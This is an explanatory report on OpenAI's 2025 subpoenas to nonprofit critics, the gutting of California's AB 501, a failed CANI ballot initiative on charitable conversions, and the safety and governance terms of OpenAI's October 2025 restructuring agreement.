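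The remaining three requests went much further. OpenAI wanted "Documents sufficient to show all of ENCODE’s funding sources", with every donor's name and the amount and date of each gift. It also wanted everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance or any possible change to it, and "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". SB 53 is a California law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Encode had worked on the bill, which was still before the legislature in August. Read literally, the SB 53 request would have included an email from Calvin to a legislator's assistant about the wording of a clause, even if nobody in the exchange had mentioned Musk.

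The demands to other groups followed a similar pattern:

- OpenAI asked the Midas Project for all its funding sources and all its documents about OpenAI's structure and about possible investments in OpenAI by for-profit companies. Kwon pointed out that this subpoena didn't mention SB 53.
- It asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills. One was SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and the other was AB 501, which might have blocked the restructuring.
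- It asked the San Francisco Foundation a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, and then for everything connected with OpenAI's structure and governance, according to Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer.

Bell thought OpenAI was trying to find out what the foundation was planning. She told Field that her colleagues had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and said they had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise.

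### Calvin's and Johnston's accounts

Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner on a Tuesday evening when a sheriff's deputy knocked with a subpoena. OpenAI had subpoenaed both Encode and Calvin personally, as Krietzberg (2025) also reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. Calvin said little about the subpoenas until Newsom had signed SB 53, because he didn't want a dispute between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. He published his account on X on 10 October, and it spread widely.

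Calvin accepted that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith if it had only written to Encode's office and asked about Musk, but he objected to the demand for his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, he told Goldman (2025) that OpenAI's behaviour over SB 53 had received too little attention. During negotiations over the bill, OpenAI had urged Newsom's office to treat companies as compliant if they signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main requirements. Kwon replied that OpenAI had never opposed the bill and only suggested ways to make it consistent with other standards.

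Johnston, the Midas Project's only employee, was travelling in California on 19 August when his roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. OpenAI had hired a process server from a local firm, Smoking Gun Investigations, to deliver them. Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email. He wrote on X that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Instead, he said, it wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had talked to about the restructuring.

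The home visits are the weakest evidence of intimidation in the two men's accounts. Lawyers usually have to deliver a federal subpoena by hand. Kwon said that OpenAI's law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin told Field that he was so surprised by the visit that he gave the deputy a fist bump. Musk's side was at least as persistent. According to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, his process servers and investigators tried 11 times to reach a former interim chief executive of OpenAI before a judge let him send the subpoena by FedEx. OpenAI's subpoenas stand out for how much the company requested and from whom.

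### What the law lets a company ask of outsiders

In a federal lawsuit, a party's lawyers can issue a subpoena to an outsider without first asking a judge. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the process then works like this:

1. The documents have to be relevant to somebody's claim or defence in the case. The request also has to be proportionate, which depends on how important the information is, who else has it, and whether the likely benefit justifies the burden and expense.
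2. The recipient can object in writing, normally within 14 days. It then doesn't have to hand over the disputed documents unless a judge orders it to.
3. The two sides' lawyers usually try to agree on a narrower request.
4. If they fail, the party that wants the documents can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The recipient can also ask a judge to cancel it (to "quash" it) or limit it. A judge who enforces a subpoena over an objection must protect the outsider from significant expense.

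Benjamin Mann, a former OpenAI employee, made such an objection in another case, in which the plaintiffs wanted to question him under oath about OpenAI. The *Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025) argues that he wasn't a party, that he had no unique information, that the plaintiffs hadn't tried to get the same information from OpenAI, and that testifying would be too great a burden. It also asks the judge to limit the time and topics if he does have to testify.

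Musk was a party to the lawsuit, so the nonprofits could have argued that OpenAI should ask him directly which groups he had funded. Meta made a similar argument when it resisted a request for its own documents about Musk's bid, according to Malay Mail (2025). OpenAI could answer that it didn't trust Musk to tell the truth, and that he might have sent money through intermediaries whose names would appear only in the recipients' records. That would justify a narrow question to each group about Musk and his associates, but not a demand for the names of all its donors.

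Advocacy groups also have some protection under the First Amendment. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing a civil rights group to hand over its membership list, because exposure could frighten people out of joining. The protection also applies to subpoenas from a private company like OpenAI, because a judge who enforces one uses the government's power.

The most relevant decision for a case in California is *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). Opponents of the state's ban on same-sex marriage sought internal messages from the campaign for the ban, and a federal appeals court refused to give them the campaign's private strategy discussions. Under *Perry*, a group must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from taking part. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant, that its request is carefully tailored,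 and that it can't get the information elsewhere.

The Midas Project could have met the first requirement easily. Former OpenAI employees had spoken to Johnston in confidence for the OpenAI Files, and they would be less likely to do so again if OpenAI could read their messages. But the protection in *Perry* covered only messages among the campaign's core group. It might not have covered Calvin's messages to legislators' offices or students, in which case he would have had to rely on the ordinary rules about relevance and burden.

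Donors' names have stronger protection. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their largest donors to the attorney general. The state wanted the names to help detect fraud. OpenAI had a weaker reason to want the names of donors with no link to Musk.

### What the judge decided and what OpenAI received

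No judge appears to have ruled on whether any of the seven nonprofits had to comply. The closest decision concerned Musk's bid for OpenAI. The magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case had at first let OpenAI investigate Musk's attempts to acquire it, but reconsidered in August 2025, citing "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was seeking under that permission. Musk's lawyers had argued that he and xAI had already handed over documents about the bid, and that the rest was irrelevant to the current phase of the case.

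On 29 August the judge blocked further inquiries into the bid and any role Meta or Zuckerberg played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The judge was postponing these inquiries, not refusing them for good, but the ruling weakened the basis for at least one of the requests to Encode, which was about the same bid. Some critics overstated the significance of the judge's remark. thezvi presented it as a rebuke for the requests to Encode, although it concerned evidence about Musk's plans for OpenAI. The remark does show that the judge, who had initially sided with OpenAI, came to think the company was asking for too much. OpenAI served a subpoena on the Future of Life Institute almost five weeks after the ruling.

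OpenAI got very little from Encode. Calvin told Goldman that Encode had formally refused to hand over any documents and had explained that Musk didn't fund it. He said OpenAI never replied. Kwon described civil exchanges between the lawyers, with Encode's counsel saying that some documents didn't exist and refusing to provide others. The two accounts are compatible if the lawyers talked before Encode sent its formal refusal. Kwon added that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered and that the period for gathering evidence had closed.

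Johnston learned from his lawyer and other groups that he didn't have to produce everything, and by October he had not handed over all the documents OpenAI wanted. In their public accounts, the other groups describe the demands but not what, if anything, they provided.

OpenAI was also trying to keep its own documents private. Law360 reports that in September 2025 a magistrate judge ordered it to give Musk key planning documents for the restructuring. OpenAI had argued that they could influence a future takeover bid by Musk or investment by Microsoft, and its worry about a rival bidder was reasonable. But it had little need for the nonprofits' documents about the restructuring unless they mentioned Musk, because it already held the best evidence of how and why it was restructuring.

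### Kwon's defence

Kwon said that Musk was suing OpenAI to damage a competitor, and that Encode had been one of the first outsiders to support him in court. Kwon found this surprising for a group concerned with AI safety. Encode also hadn't fully disclosed its funding. He said this "raises legitimate questions about what is going on", and that a group that enters a lawsuit should expect the usual legal procedures. He described subpoenas as a routine way to gather facts.

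Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later helped with Not for Private Gain, disagreed in posts that thezvi quotes. Encode had filed an amicus brief about the public interest, as nonprofits often do, without becoming a party to the case, and Page said it was highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit for that. He noted that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had also filed an amicus brief in the case, and joked that she must be next. The journalist Timothy Lee wrote that in 20 years of covering cases like this, he had never heard of a company behaving this way.

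Encode also had a simpler reason than a secret alliance to support Musk's request. It thought a nonprofit with a duty to humanity should control AGI, and Musk's lawsuit was the only case in which anyone was asking a judge to stop the restructuring.

Kwon's explanation didn't cover the groups that had filed nothing. In a second post, he said that after Musk sued, several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Johnston answered that the Midas Project was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money.

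Both men had a point about the date, since nineteen months before October 2025 was March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit but nine months before OpenAI announced its plan. But a group's age is poor evidence of who funds it. The larger problem with Kwon's second post is that he treated opposition to the restructuring as a reason to suspect a link with Musk. By that standard, OpenAI could have subpoenaed the Teamsters or any of the law professors who had signed an open letter.

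Kwon's best argument was that lawyers routinely begin by asking for "all" documents on a subject and then negotiate, so it was unfair to concentrate on one word when most of the text was about Musk. Six of the nine requests to Encode were about Musk, if the one about takeover bids is included. His argument doesn't explain why OpenAI mentioned SB 53 at all. If OpenAI only wanted to know whether Musk was behind Encode's work on the bill, it could have asked just that, as it did about the August 2025 open letter.

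### Who was paying the critics?

One of the seven groups, the Future of Life Institute, did have a documented financial link to Musk. He gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, and in 2023 he signed its open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. These ties explain why OpenAI named the institute in its requests to Encode. But the donation came almost ten years before the restructuring, in the year he and Altman co-founded OpenAI, so it isn't evidence that he was funding opposition to the plan.

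The other groups denied any such link:

- **Encode.** Calvin said that Musk didn't fund Encode, had nothing to do with SB 53 and had never spoken to the group.
- **The Midas Project.** Johnston told Field that his group had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year, as its tax filing showed. "If Musk were funding us, he’d have to be very thrifty about it", he said. The total doesn't reveal who the donors were, but it limits how much any of them could have given.
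- **CANI.** OpenAI was suspicious partly because the group's chair, Jeffrey Gardner, lived in a house that belonged to a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners were an elderly couple who had named the company after the street's old name, Tesla Street, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had called Gardner a "prop" who was hiding an opponent's true identity, Gizmodo reported.

Page added that Encode, the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had all criticised Musk in public. The Midas Project had written that he ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". This criticism makes it less likely that the groups were secretly allied with Musk, although a secret ally might criticise him as cover.

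Ann O'Leary, one of OpenAI's lawyers, asked whether the groups' backers held shares in any of OpenAI's competitors, a broader question than whether Musk was involved. Such shares could be worth billions of dollars, and readers of the groups' reports might reasonably want to know about them too. American charities don't generally have to publish their donors' names, and Encode's statement that no outsider had paid for its brief didn't cover who paid for the rest of its work. Page thought that statement was all OpenAI needed, which is true if OpenAI was asking only about the brief.

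O'Leary's question had little bearing on the lawsuit, though, because OpenAI's counterclaims accused Musk and xAI of harassing the company. If one of Encode's donors also owned shares in Anthropic, for example, that might embarrass Encode, but it wouldn't help prove anything about Musk. OpenAI could ask the groups publicly, as O'Leary did, but it had no general right to an answer. It also sent complaints about some of its opponents to California's campaign-finance regulator, where disclosure rules do apply.

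The evidence that has emerged from the lawsuit concerns Musk's unsuccessful attempt to bring Zuckerberg into his bid (Fortune, 2025). Those exchanges aren't known to mention the nonprofits. On a page about Musk that was online in November 2026, OpenAI accuses him of running a smear campaign through intermediaries and of coordinating with Zuckerberg, but it doesn't name any of the seven groups. If OpenAI had found that Musk was paying one of them, the page would have been an obvious place to mention it. However, most of the groups' records remain private, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule out that a competitor's money reached one of them.

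### What the subpoenas cost

Encode, which has three full-time employees, found lawyers to work for free. Calvin thought this had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Groups without such help had to pay a lawyer even to find out that they could refuse. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that searching an organisation's records and answering in detail would be expensive, and that asking a court to quash the subpoena would cost just as much.

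When Johnston tried to insure The Midas Project against legal claims, every insurer turned him down. At least one told him it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk, which OpenAI had drawn him into. "It kind of made us uninsurable", he said. Even without the dispute, insurers might have hesitated to cover a tiny group that publishes accusations against a very rich company.

The San Francisco Foundation wanted people to ask what would happen to the nonprofit's assets, but Bell complained that they were reading about subpoenas instead. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general made their decisions. The groups kept campaigning, and Calvin's story brought them more coverage than many of their letters had.

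The subpoenas also hurt OpenAI. In 2026 The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed them among the reasons leaders of other charities were uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation, which hopes to work with many of those charities.

### Criticism from inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Calvin's account by writing on X that "this doesn’t seem great". He said he was speaking only for himself and acknowledged that his criticism might put his career at risk. He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but he thought OpenAI could fight Musk over things that were already public, and that it had plenty of constructive ways to take part in debates about laws such as SB 53. He warned that people come to misuse power through many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges.

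Achiam compared the subpoenas to what he considered OpenAI's worst crisis, the 2024 revelations about its silence agreements with departing employees. He recalled that everyone had acted quickly to fix that problem. He concluded that OpenAI could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy". His post shows how the subpoenas looked to a senior employee, but he did not claim to know who had approved them or why. Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas.

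OpenAI's leaders responded differently this time. Kwon defended the subpoenas in both of his posts, and OpenAI has not publicly apologized or announced any change in how it deals with critics in court. thezvi thought OpenAI could have repaired much of the damage by admitting that its lawyers had gone too far.

### Lawfulness, proportion and intent

OpenAI was entitled to send subpoenas to outsiders. The trial judge had allowed its harassment claims against Musk to go forward, and proof that he was secretly paying for campaigns against OpenAI could have supported them. Even Page accepted that OpenAI could seek such information from third parties if it had good grounds and kept its requests narrow. Grimmelmann found it "really hard" to see how these groups' funding was relevant, especially when the suggested links to Musk were so speculative. Page's view is more convincing for the questions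 about Musk, but the demands for every donor and every document about SB 53 would probably have failed if OpenAI had asked a judge to enforce them. That doesn't make sending them illegal, although judges can penalise lawyers who don't take reasonable steps to spare outsiders an undue burden.

The demands were out of proportion to what OpenAI needed. It could have asked each group whether Musk was funding it, a question Johnston said he would gladly have answered. It could have limited the subpoenas to Musk and his associates. Grimmelmann suggested it could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. He thought demands like these might be appropriate between two giant companies, but called making them of small nonprofits "really oppressive". Kwon's reply that lawyers narrow such requests through negotiation is less persuasive when one side is worth $500 billion and the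 other has a single employee.

OpenAI's intent is harder to establish. It chose groups that opposed its restructuring, asked them about bills it had tried to change, and did so while officials were still deciding whether to object to its plan. It questioned the San Francisco Foundation about Musk after the foundation had already denied any connection. All of this is consistent with Calvin's belief that the lawsuit was a pretext, but also with OpenAI having become convinced that Musk was behind its troubles. OpenAI's interest in Tesla Place suggests that at least some of its suspicion was real, since it would have had little reason to investigate who owned a critic's house if it needed only an excuse. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have gone to court when Encode refused to comply, which it might have done if it had wanted to wear the group down.

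Lee offered a third explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely, though he wasn't sure this was any better. He had called the tactics "scorched-earth". Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined the former employees' brief against the company, thought that description "extremely hyperbolic". On the public evidence, OpenAI was at least careless about frightening small organisations, but nobody has shown that it meant to frighten them. Its instructions to its lawyers might settle the question, but attorney-client privilege normally keeps those secret.

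## What happened when opponents turned to the legislature and the ballot?

Neither attempt changed the law. In spring 2025, a bill in the California legislature would have barred OpenAI's restructuring, but its author replaced the text after ten days. A ballot measure to put the restructured company under a new state board failed in August 2026 for lack of signatures. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed, sponsored both.

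### What AB 501 would have barred

Diane Papan, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, introduced AB 501 in February 2025 as a minor bill about how many people must sign a nonprofit's founding papers. On 24 March she replaced it with a ban on certain charities becoming businesses, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *AB 501*. The new text didn't name OpenAI. It applied to any "startup venture capital nonprofit", meaning a charity that met at least three of these six conditions within ten years:

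- It received $100 million or more in revenue over five years.
- It created or controlled a for-profit business that raised more than $1 billion from outsiders.
- Its officers, directors or employees received a stake in that business, or the promise of one.
- Most of its directors left within 12 months.
- It paid its directors and senior staff more than $5 million in one year.
- Pay made up more than 75% of its spending in one year.

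OpenAI met the second and third conditions, and the fourth seems to describe what happened to its board after Altman's dismissal. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) described the bill as covering nonprofits with at least $100 million in revenue, but a charity with less could still have met three of the other conditions.

The bill would have stopped such a charity from becoming a for-profit company or transferring assets worth more than $100 million to one, whatever the price. Transfers to the same buyer over five years would have counted together, so a charity selling a company $30 million of patents a year would have exceeded the limit in the fourth year.

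The limit on transfers mattered more for OpenAI, because under the December 2024 plan its nonprofit would have remained a charity but given up control of the business. The bill counted the right to control something as an asset, and giving up even partial control as a transfer. *Not for Private Gain* argued a month later that existing law already prohibited such a deal. Read literally, the bill might also have barred the milder plan of May 2025, under which the nonprofit would exchange its capped stake for ordinary shares.

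Papan's text also required the attorney general, Rob Bonta, to "take all necessary actions" to enforce the ban. That would have left him little room to make the kind of deal he reached with OpenAI that October.

The bill might have come too late, though, because a California bill passed in 2025 would normally have taken effect on 1 January 2026, two months after OpenAI completed the restructuring. Papan would have needed a two-thirds vote in each house to make the law effective immediately. Otherwise, the pending bill could have stopped the restructuring only by frightening OpenAI's investors.

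### Why the text changed

On 3 April Papan removed everything about charities and made AB 501 a bill about aircraft liens, which are claims on an aircraft for unpaid bills. In counties without a newspaper, anyone selling an aircraft to recover such a debt would have had to post notices in five public places instead of three. She made the change "without announcement", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). The legislative history lists the change among the "author's amendments". No committee had voted on the bill by then.

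Papan said she needed more time to work on it, according to Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025), but she never restored the ban. AB 501 became law in September 2026 as an unopposed measure that raised the maximum penalty for filing false liens from $5,000 to $15,000.

The bill's supporters suspected that OpenAI was behind the change. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the AI researcher Gary Marcus had all signed a petition for the bill. In *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit*, Marcus wrote that "Rumor has it that Altman called Papan just before the change", and asked journalists to find out what Altman had told her. He gave no source, and no public evidence confirms the call. Even if Altman did phone her, that wouldn't show what changed her mind, since companies lobby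 legislators all the time. Papan might have concluded that the bill was badly drafted, or that she should leave the matter to Bonta, who was already investigating. The suspicion is understandable, though, because her stated reason doesn't explain why she dropped the subject completely.

### Who was behind CANI?

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Governor Gavin Newsom, wrote to CANI requesting a meeting and the names of its funders, and asking whether it was coordinating with Elon Musk. She said she was asking because several of CANI's public positions "echo themes and language" in Musk's campaign against OpenAI. Politico reported the letter on 1 May 2025, four weeks after Papan replaced the bill.

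CANI's spokesperson, Becky Warren, replied that Musk did not fund the coalition and that OpenAI was trying to distract people. She called CANI "grassroots" and named two funders, Lessig and the family of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in November 2024. The police found that Balaji had killed himself, but his family believes he was murdered and has publicly asked Musk to look into the death.

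That appeal connects Musk to one of CANI's funders, but it isn't evidence that he gave CANI money. Politico found no definite sign of a link to Musk apart from OpenAI's suggestions. Still, readers had reason to ask who was paying for the campaign, because Warren named only some of the funders and CANI was too new to have filed a tax return. State records listed a lawyer from a prominent political law firm as CANI's agent, though small campaigns also hire such lawyers.

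In July 2025 OpenAI complained to the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state agency that enforces California's rules on lobbying and campaign money. It accused CANI of breaking lobbying law and concealing ties to Musk. O'Leary wrote that CANI had "committed multiple violations of the Political Reform Act" and asked for immediate action, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025).

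Warren's denial in May had addressed the claim about Musk, but not whether CANI had filed the right lobbying reports. The FPPC does not appear to have announced a decision on the complaint.

OpenAI had a better case for asking the FPPC to investigate CANI than for demanding donors' names through Musk's lawsuit. Groups that try to influence legislation have to follow disclosure rules, and the FPPC could check whether CANI had done so without giving OpenAI its private messages. But lobbying reports mainly show what a group spends and whom it pays, so CANI could have followed the rules and still kept a donor's name private. Evidence that it had broken them would not show that Musk had funded it.

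### A state board to oversee conversions

OpenAI had completed the restructuring by the end of 2025, so CANI tried to change what happened afterward. Californians can put a proposed law to a statewide vote if they collect enough signatures. On 1 December, Balaji's mother, Poornima Ramarao, filed initiative 25-0032. CANI sponsored the campaign, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*.

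The first version would have covered research charities with assets over $1 billion and a stated mission of benefiting humanity or the public. A board of seven to nine people could have reversed any conversion to for-profit status made since 1 January 2024, including OpenAI's restructuring. Its members would have included a Nobel laureate and up to two former employees of a regulated organisation.

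Ramarao then amended the measure. The new version would have set up a seven-member Charitable Trust Oversight Board, but neither the official summary nor the state's financial analysis mentions a direct power to reverse conversions. *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026), from the Legislative Analyst's Office, describes a penalty that could have had much the same effect. An organisation that broke the terms of its "conversion agreement" with the state would have had to pay at least the full market value of its assets. The state could have spent the money only on charitable work consistent with the original nonprofit's mission.

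For a company worth $500 billion, such a penalty would amount to confiscation. OpenAI had always denied that it was converting, so it would probably have disputed that its October 2025 agreement was a conversion agreement.

The measure would also have let any member of the public sue over a violation that neither the board nor the state's Department of Justice was pursuing, and keep 25% to 50% of the money awarded. For the maximum $20 million fine for evading the law, that share would have been $5 million to $10 million. Rewards that large would have encouraged people to report real violations, but also to bring weak cases in the hope of a settlement.

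California Attorney General Bonta's office gave the initiative the official title "Regulates certain nonprofit research organizations and associated for-profit entities". The office's summary, *Initiative 25-0032A1* (2026), lists two requirements that would have greatly changed OpenAI's position. A nonprofit controlling a converted company would have had to appoint independent directors and put "public benefit" ahead of profit. A regulated company developing advanced AI would also have needed the board's approval before "materially expanding technological capabilities".

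The first of these would have gone beyond the October agreement, under which OpenAI's mission comes before profit only on safety and security. The second might have covered every major new model, and it had little to do with charity law. It would have applied to OpenAI because it began as a charity, while a competitor that had always been a business could have released an equally powerful model without asking.

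The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on costs, expected the state to spend between a few million and tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly more than $100 million. Fees and penalties would generally have covered this. The analysts doubted whether the state and federal constitutions would allow every provision. They also said companies might change their operations in California in response, which would affect tax revenue.

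### Why it never reached the ballot

Ramarao needed 546,651 valid signatures, or 5% of the votes cast for governor in 2022. The state cleared her to start collecting on 4 February 2026 and gave her until 3 August, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). The November 2026 ballot had an earlier deadline, because officials had to finish checking signatures by 25 June. They recommended submitting the signatures by 17 April so that they could check a random sample instead of every name.

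To qualify by random sample, a petition needed a projected 601,317 valid signatures, as the California Secretary of State noted in announcing another measure. Ramarao would therefore have needed more than 8,300 a day for ten weeks. The state settled the November ballot on 25 June with 14 measures, and hers was not among them. On 14 August the state elections analyst Joan Hackeling announced in *Failure of 2009, Related to Charitable Assets* (2026) that the petition had failed, because the signatures filed across all counties fell short of the number required. (The "2009" is a tracking number.)

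The notice doesn't give the number of signatures CANI collected or indicate whether it seriously tried to collect them. Lack of money may explain the failure, since signature drives typically cost millions of dollars. Other explanations are possible, because a children's safety measure backed by OpenAI also failed that August, even though OpenAI could easily have paid for signatures. Ramarao's proposal never went to a vote, so its failure is weak evidence of public opinion.

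### Alexander Oldham's two measures

On the day Ramarao filed her initiative, Alexander Oldham, a San Francisco Bay Area man with no political experience, filed two of his own. One would have created a commission to approve AI companies' plans for serving the public and to require the companies to help workers who lost jobs to AI. The other would have created a separate AI safety commission. Oldham told Politico that he wrote both himself, using chatbots for help on legal points, and wanted only to raise awareness, according to SFist (2026).

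OpenAI looked into Oldham's background and found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic. His mother was a friend of, and former investor with, Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI filed its second complaint about its opponents, asking the FPPC to investigate. It also questioned whether Oldham was connected to CANI.

Oldham didn't dispute the family tie or that he knew Ravine, but he called his stepsister's job at Anthropic "a pure coincidence". He said that he and his stepsister had not been close since his stepfather died 20 years earlier, and that he had met Ravine a few times about a decade ago. He also said he had never heard of CANI. Anthropic said it had nothing to do with the measures and opposed them, and it objected to "what appears to be a personal attack on one of our employees".

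It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask questions about three similar filings on one day. By February, the official summaries of Ramarao's measure and Oldham's first one both described a seven-member body whose approval companies would need before expanding their AI's capabilities. But Ramarao had amended her text after Oldham filed his, and Bonta's office wrote both summaries, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the two had worked together in December.

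Oldham's first measure also casts doubt on the theory that Anthropic was involved, because it was aimed at nonprofits and public benefit corporations (PBCs), and Anthropic is a PBC. According to the summary reproduced in Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*, the measure covered those incorporated "under California law". OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so the measure might not have applied to it.

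Oldham withdrew both measures in late February, three weeks after the state had cleared them for signatures. He blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI" and called himself naive. SFist doesn't describe a specific threat beyond OpenAI's inquiries and complaint. Those could still have frightened someone who had worked for his family's small boat-charter business and had no campaign behind him. The FPPC does not appear to have announced a finding against him.

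### How the routes compared

The California charities and the open letter's signers had asked Bonta to use powers he already had. CANI wanted a new law, which could restrict OpenAI more but was much harder to pass.

| | Petition to the attorney general | Bill | Ballot measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Staff and lawyers' time | Lobbying | Usually millions of dollars for signatures, then a campaign |
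| Disclosure | Petitioners don't generally have to name donors | Lobbying reports | Campaign finance reports above a threshold |
| Who can stop it | The attorney general | The author, a committee, either house or the governor | The proponent, the voters or the courts |
| What it could bind | OpenAI, under existing law | Any charity that fits the definition | Research charities that convert, seek to convert or transfer large assets, and the companies that result or receive the assets |

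Ballot campaigns face stricter disclosure rules than letters to Bonta, which helps explain why OpenAI took its complaints about CANI and Oldham to the FPPC. In a letter about an unrelated case, the FPPC explained that even an organisation formed for nonpolitical purposes can become a campaign committee once its contributions or spending pass a threshold. Writing to Bonta does not require registering as a committee. If OpenAI was right that competitors were paying its critics, those payments would have been hardest to hide in a ballot campaign.

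A successful initiative would also have lasted longer than an agreement that a future attorney general could renegotiate. California's legislature can't amend a voter-approved law without another public vote unless that law allows it (Ballotpedia, 2025). This would have protected the new board from lobbying but made drafting mistakes difficult to correct. OpenAI's own child-safety initiative, as first filed, contained a clause that could have cancelled other AI safety measures if the initiative won more votes than they did. If both initiatives had reached the ballot, OpenAI might have argued that the clause cancelled at least the board's power over new AI models.

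Papan and Oldham could each end their proposals alone, without a public vote. OpenAI couldn't end the petition from about 60 organisations by persuading or frightening a single signatory, but the petition still depended on Bonta's willingness to act.

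## How much did the campaigns change the final deal?

The October 2025 agreement gave OpenAI's critics much more than the December 2024 plan had offered, but less than they had asked for. The nonprofit kept control of safety decisions and of appointments to the company's board. It lost the profit caps, its claim to AGI and its power to manage the business. The attorneys general, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, negotiated these terms, so the campaigners' influence depends mostly on how much they affected the two offices' demands. The evidence that they did is strongest for the mission's priority in safety decisions and the survival of OpenAI's Charter.

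### What changed after December 2024

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025) compares the final deal with OpenAI's original plan and with the previous structure. The table uses the same comparison.

| | Structure since 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
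| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Approves safety and security decisions, appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| State oversight of the business | Yes, through the nonprofit | Almost none | Yes, over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not promised | Yes |
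| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No | No |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, with the rest of the Charter |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |

The December plan was a short announcement, and some of the improvements in the table are on points it didn't mention, not points OpenAI had refused. The plan may also have been an opening bid. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours called it "quite an ambit claim", meaning a demand for more than one expects to get. If he was right, OpenAI would have settled for less even without much opposition, and the difference between the two plans overstates what anyone won.

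OpenAI's rising value explains only part of the increase in the nonprofit's stake. In January 2025, $30 billion was about 19% of OpenAI's latest valuation ($157 billion) and 9% of the one it was reportedly seeking ($340 billion). At the October valuation of $500 billion, the same percentages would have been worth roughly $45 billion to $95 billion. The larger percentage accounts for the other $35 billion to $85 billion of the final $130 billion. Obsolete, which had predicted a payment of tens of billions, instead attributed the higher figure entirely to OpenAI's rising value.

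### The most important conditions

Critics usually count twenty conditions, although the memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI lists 21.

Not For Private Gain was most pleased with a rule for the directors of the new public benefit corporation (PBC). On safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, the directors can't weigh the revenue the company would lose by delaying it. When they decide what to charge for ChatGPT or which laws to lobby against, they can still balance the mission against profit. The company can't change the rule, which is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, without the nonprofit's written consent. Tyler Whitmer, one of Not For Private Gain's organisers, told 80,000 Hours that the wording would also help shareholders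 who wanted to sue the company for neglecting safety.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or stop its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee must remain part of the nonprofit, and the PBC must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over safety and security. But these requirements mostly preserve powers the committee already had under a board resolution of 15 September 2024. OpenAI has not published the resolution, so outsiders don't know exactly how far those powers extend. Whitmer thought the committee might be able to decide what counts as a safety issue. He worried more about whether its four part-time members would be willing to block a product worth billions of dollars.

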